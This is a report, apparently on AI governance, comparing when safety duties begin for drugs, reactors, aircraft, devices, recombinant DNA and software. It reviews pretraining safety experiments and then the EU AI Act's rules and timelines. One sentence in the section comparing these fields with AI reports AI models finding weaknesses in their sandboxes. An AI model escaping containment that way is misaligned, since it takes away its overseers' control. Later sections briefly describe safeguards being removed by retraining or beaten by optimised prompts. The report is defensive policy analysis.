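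The company must then show more as more people are exposed. Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 trials up to several hundred, and Phase 3 trials up to several thousand. A Phase 1 plan can be brief, except on matters critical to safety. The animal tests required depend on the trial's length and what it involves.

Even so, animal tests can fail to predict harm in people. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after their first dose of an antibody called TGN1412, although the dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. All six survived. European regulators afterwards advised lower starting doses for risky new drugs and a gap between dosing the first volunteers, so that a severe reaction in one could be noticed before the others received the drug.

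Regulators can also speed up an early check without moving it to a different stage of development. In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot programme to speed up first-in-human trials while keeping its safety standards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a process in which companies submit their material in instalments.

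### Before it is built: nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets involved years before a reactor has fuel, and so before it can release any radiation. Stix and colleagues explain that an applicant must obtain a construction permit before building starts. Its preliminary safety analysis must assess the risk to the public and show how the plant will meet set design criteria. Before the plant runs, the applicant also needs an operating licence, which requires a final safety analysis and a physical security plan. It can apply for the permit and the licence together. Testing reactors go through much the same process, even though they exist for research.

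The early review makes sense because correcting a reactor's design costs far less before construction than after it. Regulators also come under pressure to approve a plant that has already been built. In 1961 the US Supreme Court let a company build the Fermi 1 reactor, near Detroit, on the understanding that regulators would settle the open questions about its safety before it ran. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once the owners had spent millions, the momentum would favour them over the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. The accident does not prove that an earlier refusal would have been right, but Douglas's point about momentum applies to any expensive project that regulators judge only at the end.

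Aircraft makers begin safety analysis during design, when they list each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design before an airline can carry passengers in the aircraft. Test flights come between these two steps and need their own certificate. Stix and colleagues note that the applicant must tell the FAA the purpose of the flights, roughly how many there will be and where they will take place. The pilot must stay inside that area and away from densely populated places, which limits how many people the first flights put at risk.

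Aviation also has an unusually precise limit on risk. Campos and colleagues cite FAA guidance from 1988 that catastrophic failures should occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They describe this as a limit on catastrophic accidents in general, but engineers apply it separately to each kind of failure.

The number comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which about a tenth resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them:

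10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

In a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure as likely as the limit allows would happen about once every 33 years.

Nobody can run a test for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from smaller failures they can measure. If each of two hydraulic systems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. If one burst pipe can disable both, multiplying the two chances gives the wrong answer. The analysis also depends on assumptions about people. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

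Under the international standard ISO 14971, medical device makers keep a risk management file that records a device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, its hazards, the level of risk they will accept and the evidence that its safeguards work. They start the file during design, when they can still remove a hazard, for instance by shaping a feeding tube's connector so that it cannot fit an intravenous line. Later, they may have to settle for a warning label.

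When the FDA introduced design controls for medical devices in 1996, it left out early concept and feasibility work and applied them once a company decided to develop a design. The legal duty to manage risks therefore begins well before the company needs FDA approval to try a higher-risk device on patients. Regulators may not see the resulting records until they inspect the company or review the device for sale.

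### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

All these fields now have settled rules, but molecular biologists had none in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg could not rule that out, so he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed a fairly simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and it was clear that many laboratories would soon be able to do the same.

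In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

They urged caution about adding other animal DNA to bacteria but proposed no limits on most of biology. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The moratorium was voluntary, but scientists appear to have observed it.

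About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had almost no data on the hazards and disagreed about how serious the hazards were. They reached agreement by estimating the risk of each class of experiment and matching it with a level of containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, meaning bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Most of the work could resume on these terms. They advised against a few experiments, including some with highly dangerous pathogens, even with the best containment then available.

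The NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, three of biological containment and a list of forbidden experiments. Universities had to set up committees to check the work. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while companies could do so voluntarily. Some members of the public still thought the rules were too lax. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments, and the suspension lasted several months.

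Meanwhile, researchers began to measure the danger. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, under maximum containment in case the fears were justified. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment. By about 1982, most experiments no longer needed the NIH's approval in advance.

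This was an early start, since the scientists acted before anyone had been hurt and before companies had products to defend. It was also adaptive. The pause covered a few experiments and lasted months, an agency was responsible for gathering evidence, and the rules could be loosened or tightened.

It is harder to say whether the precautions were necessary. No known epidemic came from this research, but we would expect that whether the containment worked or there was never much danger. Some signatories of the letter, including James Watson, later thought the alarm had been excessive. AI developers would find the episode hard to copy. The biologists were a fairly small community with one dominant funder, which could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. The organisers also made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

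### Software and social media

No general law requires a company to show that a new word processor or social network is safe before launching it. The exceptions depend on what the software is for. Medical device rules cover code that controls an insulin pump, and aviation rules cover code that controls an aircraft. Other developers commonly release a feature to a small share of users, watch what happens and withdraw it if something breaks.

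This makes sense for most software. A fault in a calendar app does little harm, the developer can fix it within hours, and reviewing each release beforehand would take longer than writing it. A review of new social networks would also give officials a say over where people may speak.

It works less well when harm builds up slowly across a population. A company can see within an hour that a new feature crashes phones, but it may take years to learn whether the feature makes teenagers unhappy. By then Collingridge's dilemma applies, and the feature is hard to remove.

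The European Union has added some duties, mostly for services that are already large. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks to society every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to affect those risks critically. A new platform can therefore gain tens of millions of users before this duty applies. Two other EU laws apply earlier but cover narrower risks. Organisations must assess the effect on people's privacy before they begin high-risk processing of personal data, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers of connected products to consider cybersecurity from the planning stage.

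AI regulation has largely followed the software pattern. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to assumptions taken from the regulation of ordinary products, namely that development finishes before use begins, that danger comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore start when the product reaches the market. They contrast this approach with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must send regulators their trial plans before the trials begin.

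### The rules compared

| Technology | Act that first triggers a duty | What the developer must show or do | To whom | Why the trigger lies there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens (US) | Possessing a listed agent | Pass security checks; provide safety and security plans if asked | Department of Health and Human Services | Theft or escape needs no sale, and microbes multiply |
| Recombinant DNA (US, 1976) | Starting a covered experiment | Containment matched to the estimated risk | University committee and NIH | An escaped organism might spread |
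| New chemicals (US) | Exposing staff in company research outside a controlled laboratory | Review known health risks and warn those exposed | Staff and outside researchers | They are the first people exposed |
| | Commercial manufacture | Send existing data 90 days ahead | EPA | Many more people come into contact with the substance |
| Pesticides (US) | Field testing above a small scale | Earlier toxicity results and a test plan | EPA | The substance enters the open environment |
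| Drugs (US) | First human trial | Animal or laboratory evidence that the trial is reasonably safe | FDA and a review board | A volunteer cannot undo a dose |
| Nuclear plants (US) | Starting construction | A preliminary safety analysis | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A finished plant is hard to change or refuse |
| Aircraft (US) | First test flight | Purpose, area and other safety information | FAA | The crew and people below are at risk |
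| | Certification for service | That the design meets safety standards | FAA | Passengers are at risk |
| Medical devices (US and EU) | Decision to develop a design | A risk file, kept up to date | Regulators and inspectors, later | The maker can still remove hazards |
| Ordinary software and social media | None in general before launch | Nothing in general | Nobody | Most faults seem small and easy to fix |

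The legal duties in these fields tend to begin when the first serious exposure can occur, often well before sale. The rules for pathogens, pesticides, drugs and test flights fit this pattern closely, but those for chemicals fit it less well, since a company's laboratory staff may handle a new substance before anybody has tested it.

Nuclear plants and medical devices fit this pattern less well, because the duty to manage risk starts before anyone is exposed. If regulators waited for exposure, developers would already have made the important design choices. So there seem to be two reasons to start at a given point: someone is about to be exposed, or the developer is about to do something that will be hard to undo. Risk management for software starts later than either reason would suggest, and only partly because software faults are easier to repair.

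Several of the rules also exempt small, well-contained work. A greenhouse trial needs no pesticide permit, and a chemist who treats an unknown substance as dangerous does not have to study its risks first. Researchers need these exemptions to gather the evidence that the later stages require, but the exempt work is only as safe as its containment.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Serious exposure to a frontier model's risks begins before release. Under the pathogen rule, an AI developer's duties would begin when it held weights dangerous enough to be worth stealing. The drug rule would call for evidence of reasonable safety before staff first used the model on live systems, and the nuclear rule would require a review before a very expensive training run. The pesticide rule would exempt small experiments in a sandbox. Stix and colleagues draw on some of these precedents when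 they recommend checks before internal use.

Regulators cannot copy such a rule unchanged for AI, because AI differs from these technologies in ways that affect when risk management should begin. Some of these differences are reasons to begin earlier.

An exemption for contained work gives less protection in AI than in chemistry. A stored chemical does not look for a way out, but a model may find a weakness in its sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. The developer therefore has to show that the sandbox would hold throughout training, because the model will be more capable at the end than at the start.

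Quantity is also a poor guide to the danger of an AI system. A gram of pesticide can do less harm than a tonne, but a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. The EPA's special treatment of microbes, which can multiply, is therefore a better precedent for AI than its 10-acre limit for pesticide tests.

A drug company names the disease it hopes to treat, and a test pilot keeps to an agreed area. These limits make their risk assessments manageable. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such limits, so it needs more time to think about misuse. Douglas's worry about momentum also applies to a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, particularly if the people judging the model work for that company.

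Other differences favour a later start, at least for granting permission. Engineers can work out a good deal about a reactor from its drawings before it exists. A chemist can test a few milligrams of a substance, or infer its toxicity from similar molecules. Developers can't learn as much about a finished model from the plan for its training run, even with scaling laws. Before training, an authority could sensibly ask about the developer's security, risk tolerance and testing plans, but it couldn't sensibly ask for proof that the model will be safe.

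The pathogen list is short and contains organisms already known to kill. Nobody can draw up a comparable list of AI models before they exist, and test results would identify the dangerous ones better than training compute does. A developer can also test a model thousands of times without endangering volunteers, as long as the sandbox contains the model, whereas a drug company has to give a drug to people to find out how it affects them.

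A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but no one can withdraw a dose of a drug that a patient has already taken. This is a fair reason to tolerate more uncertainty in a small, closely monitored release, but not when publishing a model's weights, which can't be recalled.

The most awkward difference is that AI's risks are harder to measure. Hazards in other fields are often physical and narrower, and engineers can usually measure them. The aviation limit relies on records of past accidents, a clear unit of exposure (the flight hour) and failures that engineers can treat as independent. AI has no long record of catastrophes, and it is not obvious whether to measure exposure per conversation, training run or year. Safeguards may also fail together, for example when two copies of the same model check each other's work. Campos and colleagues give an example of an AI risk tolerance that is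 much cruder than the aviation limit: no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

AI developers need not wait to manage risks until they can measure them as well as aircraft makers do. The United States was licensing nuclear reactors in the 1950s, but the first full study of the probability of reactor accidents did not appear until 1975. In the meantime, regulators assumed a severe accident, required a strong containment building and kept most large reactors away from city centres. These rules were blunt and sometimes wasteful, but regulators could apply them before anyone knew the odds. The biologists at Asilomar similarly chose containment levels by informed guesswork and revised them later. An AI developer can likewise secure its weights and strengthen its sandbox without first calculating the chance that either will fail.

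## Evidence on whether acting early costs less and works better

The worked example of a developer choosing between acting, waiting and preparing assumed that a safeguard costs four times as much to add late. Software engineers often make the stronger claim that a mistake can cost a hundred times as much to fix at the end of a project as at the beginning. The evidence for this is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests, although some mistakes do become very expensive to undo. Early action may also work better. The evidence on that comes from construction accidents, old health warnings and recent experiments on language models.

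### The cost of fixing software late

The hundredfold figure comes from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who published early data in 1976 and a curve in the textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). The curve shows the cost of fixing an error at each stage of a project. For large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before the customer receives the software, but it rises much less for small ones. Boehm's figures came from IBM, the defence contractor TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs.

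It is reasonable to expect such a curve, because a team that changes one sentence in a specification after writing the program may have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and part of the manual.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the data behind this belief. Nearly every citation they followed led to Boehm's book or related work, and nobody had published the original data points. For some of those points, it was unclear whether "cost" meant hours or money. One later paper listed nine sets of figures as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

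They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The programmers had timed their own work and recorded the stages at which each error entered the project and was removed. A design error took a median of 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing, near the end of the project. For coding errors, the figures were 10 and 13 minutes. The time to fix requirements errors rose from 13 minutes to 24, but individual fixes varied so much that the increase could have been due to chance. Only planning errors showed a statistically significant increase, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 minutes when programmers were testing individual pieces of code, which is a threefold rise and far less than a hundredfold one.

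These were mostly small projects, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method that has programmers inspect their work at every stage, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The records also stop before delivery, when fixes may be most expensive, and do not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that on large projects an error found after delivery costs 137 or 117 times as much to fix as one found early, but their data are also unavailable.

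When late repairs are cheap, early work may be the reason. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code, on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing. Boehm's explanation was that the team had removed the risks in the system's basic structure at the start. The teams in the 171 projects likewise removed 44% of their errors before coding began.

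The study compares different errors found at different times, so it cannot show what would have happened if a team had found the same error earlier. It also counts programmers' time but not harm to users. It still rules out a fixed multiplier that developers could apply to every mistake. An AI developer may be able to rewrite an output filter in an afternoon, but removing something from the pretraining data after the model has learned from it requires training the model again.

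### Construction accidents that trace back to design

An architect can make a roof safer to build by raising the parapet to at least 42 inches, so that it also serves as a guardrail. In *An Analysis of Construction Accidents from a Design Perspective*, Behm (2006) examined 450 American reports of construction workers' deaths and disabling injuries to see how often design changes like this might matter. About half the reports came from workplace safety inspectors in three western states, and the rest came from a federal programme that investigates deaths to prevent similar ones.

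Behm linked an accident to design if a permanent feature of the building had contributed to it, if a design change that safety researchers had already suggested would have reduced the risk, or if a new design change could have prevented it. A "maybe" on any of these was enough. In one case a worker tripped and fell through a skylight, which the designer could have made domed and shatterproof or surrounded with a guardrail.

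Behm linked 151 of the 450 accidents, about a third, to design. The building's permanent features clearly contributed to only 14 of these. In most of the others, the designer had not caused the accident but might have made it less likely.

The share of accidents linked to design depends heavily on who wrote the reports. Behm linked 25% of the inspectors' cases to design but 42% of those from the prevention programme, and attributes the gap mainly to the greater detail in the programme's reports. A British study of 100 accidents concluded that designers could have reduced the risk in almost half. *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) gives the highest figure, about 60% of fatal accidents, from a European review of construction deaths. That figure covers every decision made before work reached the site, including poor organisation of the work, so it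 is not the share due to design alone.

Behm knew how each worker had died when judging what the designer might have done, so all of these judgements benefit from hindsight, and no second person checked them. The study has no comparison group of sites where nobody was hurt and no estimate of what the design changes would have cost. It is good evidence that designers had an early chance to prevent many accidents, but it can't be used to estimate how many deaths a design review would prevent.

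Still, a high parapet protects everyone who works on the roof, so the architect does not have to predict who will slip. Similarly, a developer can secure a model's weights before training without predicting who will try to steal them.

### Early warnings and false alarms

People who favour early action often cite the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of histories covering fourteen well-known hazards. The editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896. A clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. A warning about CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, came in 1974.

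These histories show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous. They can't show how often warnings are right, because the volume includes only cases where the warning was right and nobody acted in time. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency returned to the question in a second volume in 2013. According to PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, five of the stories in that volume illustrate the benefits of responding quickly.

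Its chapter on false alarms grew out of *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

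Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list their verdict on each case. The totals are:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
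| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A false alarm that regulators acted on | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Four out of 88 is under 5%, but the percentage depends heavily on how the cases are counted. Among the cases where the risk was either clearly real or clearly absent, 4 of 32 were false alarms, or one in eight. If regulators had acted on every unsettled case and all of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

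The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can seldom show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study also labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

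Selection may bias the count in either direction. A few books provided most of the 88 cases, and several of their authors were critics of regulation. These critics had a reason to look for needless rules, so they should have found genuine false alarms easily. They also had a reason to include real dangers, such as second-hand smoke, which lower the percentage of false alarms. The count omits alarms that everyone soon forgot and products that companies quietly dropped after a mistaken warning. The study gives good grounds to distrust lists of supposed overreactions, but it does not measure how often early warnings are wrong.

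Measuring that would require starting from a set of warnings and following each one forward. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* comes closer, judging 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Mazur looked for signs visible at the outset that separated the true warnings from the false ones, considering who had raised the alarm, what biases its supporters had and how the media covered it. Even this approach leaves out warnings that attracted no attention.

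The swine flu case shows how a reasonable early decision can still go wrong. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. One scientific adviser suggested only preparing, by making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed this option. Some members thought that distributing the vaccine after an outbreak would take too long.

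About 40 million people had received the 1976 US swine flu vaccine when officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated. The expected pandemic did not occur. The programme cost the federal government $100 million, and lawsuits roughly doubled that amount. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew, and they may be right, but advisers should at least have compared it openly with stockpiling the vaccine.

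### Filtering what a model learns

AI researchers, unlike historians, can create the same model several times and change only the safety measure. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested removing certain biology texts from the training data, so that the model would never learn facts that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put some of them back.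 Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the removed subjects, and they scored no better than chance on a version of the test that did not let them compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing when a forbidden subject comes up. The two methods performed similarly when people could only send the model messages, but filtering held up better when people could retrain the model, as anyone can after a developer publishes the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the subject that had been filtered out, more than ten times as many as earlier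 safeguards applied to finished models. Circuit breaking soon failed, even when the retraining used ordinary text unrelated to weapons.

A filtered model can still answer questions about the missing facts if a user supplies a document containing them. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, so the two methods work best together, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied documents at once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this limitation of filtering could be useful for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer could provide sensitive documents only to trusted biologists.

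This is the clearest example of a disadvantage of delay in any of these studies. Filtering adds less than 1% to the computation if the developer decides on it before training, but a developer that decides afterwards has to train the model again, which takes more than 100 times as much computation as the filter. It could instead add a late safeguard that needs less computation than retraining, but that safeguard would be easier to remove.

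The experiment is limited as evidence about timing in general because it compares an early method with a different late one. Nobody can filter a model's data after the model has learned from them, so the filtered models may have done better because filtering is a better method, not because it was applied earlier. This matters little to a developer planning a training run, who must decide whether to filter before training begins, whichever explanation is right. But the experiment doesn't show that every safeguard works better when applied sooner.

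The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge of biology, not the ability to make a weapon. Filtering may not suit other dangers. Other researchers have removed offensive and generally harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents will lack those facts. Rudeness and compliance with harmful requests do not depend on any particular fact, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to recognise and refuse it.

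### Changing the starting point within pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They used the same safety measures each time and changed only when they began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens.

The researchers used another model to rewrite harmful text rather than deleting it. The rewrites kept the useful facts and explained the danger, and the worst passages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to associate the tag with danger.

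One model was trained on this material from the start. Two others began with only safe text and switched to this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a fourth was trained only on safe text throughout. Because the late starters had not learned from unfiltered text before the switch, the experiment compares two kinds of early caution. It does not show what happens when a developer ignores safety for the first 60% of a run.

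The best starting point depended on how the finished model produced its answers. With the ordinary method, in which the model picks each word from the most likely candidates, the safest models were usually those that switched at 20% or 60%, both immediately after pretraining and after further training to follow instructions. The researchers then trained the models briefly on school mathematics, because even harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's safeguards. Switching at about 20% gave the best protection. Before any later training, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion about learning to recognise bad behaviour.

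The researchers also tried a more cautious method called SafeBeam, in which the model generates several continuations at once and drops those it rates as most likely to lead to the warning tag. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning usually worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But models that switched at 20% or 60% were much better at resisting prompts that the researchers had optimised to defeat their safeguards.

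Starting early did not appear to make the models less capable:

| When the measures began | Average on seven ability tests | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% of pretraining | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Models that started early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests with the ordinary method. With SafeBeam they refused a few more, but gave more helpful answers to the rest.

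A model that starts earlier also sees more of the safety material, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. A model that switches at 60% has only 240 billion tokens of training left. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. This rules out that more is always better, but a moderate amount might still be best regardless of when the model sees it. Giving every model the same total amount would help settle this. The error bars also do not show how much the results would change if someone repeated the pretraining, because they come from sampling each model's answers five times.

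Even the latest start in this experiment required early planning. A developer that wants to introduce rewritten text after 60% of a run has to prepare it before that point, and has to supply safe text from the beginning. Developers could reasonably plan for this before training and experiment on small models to choose when to introduce the rewritten text, although nobody yet knows whether the best point for a model of this size is also best for a frontier model.

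Neither experiment tested whether a developer can foresee what will be dangerous about a model. O'Brien and colleagues chose biology in advance and tested the models on it, and Sam and colleagues measured responses to known kinds of harmful request. A filter for biology would do nothing about a model that turned out to be good at hacking. To find out how well early risk assessments predict dangers, developers would have to list the dangers they expect before training begins, then compare that list with every danger that testers and users later find.

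## What AI laws, codes and standards require, and from when

Few rules for AI developers call for a list of expected dangers before training begins. The documents that cover the earliest work are voluntary, and most binding duties apply at release or shortly before it. Two binding duties can come earlier for very large models, but neither requires the developer to describe what could go wrong. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a compute threshold, which may be before training starts. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to register before they develop such a model in the state.

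### Voluntary standards and promises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It starts at the planning stage, because mapping a system's purpose, setting and possible effects should tell an organisation enough to make a first decision about whether to design, develop or deploy it. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect when risk management begins.

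Two ISO standards from 2023 also start risk management early. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000's general process to AI and links it to each stage of a system's life, beginning with the decision to build it. Like ISO 31000, it is only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The company must assess its AI risks at planned intervals, which it chooses, and when it proposes significant changes. A certificate covers the company's management system, not any particular model, so a buyer should still ask when a model was first assessed.

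At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether it needs to assess risks before or during training. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No authority can enforce these promises, but California and New York have since made it a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework of this kind.

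### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with particular uses and for general-purpose models. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they have certain uses, such as screening job applicants, or if they act as safety components in products such as lifts.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout each system's life. The process must cover both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Developers must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible and use other controls for the rest. They must define metrics and thresholds before testing, then test the system "as appropriate" during development and in every case before selling it or putting it into service.

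Suppose a company building a tool to screen job applications decides during design that the tool may wrongly reject qualified women at most one percentage point more often than qualified men. The company would break the rule if it instead tested the tool first and then chose a limit that the tool already met. An inspector who arrives after launch can therefore ask for records from the design stage. But the article sets no date by which the process must start, and the only fixed deadline is when the system goes on sale or into service.

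Developers do not have to comply with Article 9 yet. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, sixteen months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Companies can prepare with EN 18228, a new European standard that turns the article's requirements into a step-by-step process, as VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) explains.

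### The EU's compute threshold

For general-purpose models, the EU's duties depend on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is at least as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU.

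Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the higher threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

By the same method, the models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

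The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ compute threshold or learning that they will cross it. *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers can know this early because they allocate compute in advance. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* advises developers to estimate total compute before starting a large run.

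If a developer approves a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 5 January and plans to begin it in February, it already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 19 January, before training begins. The notice must show how much compute the developer expects to use and how it calculated that amount. The developer does not need a reply before it starts training.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but this does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission agrees with the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence does not exempt a developer from the extra duties.

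These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The EU Code of Practice, step by step

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way in detail. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

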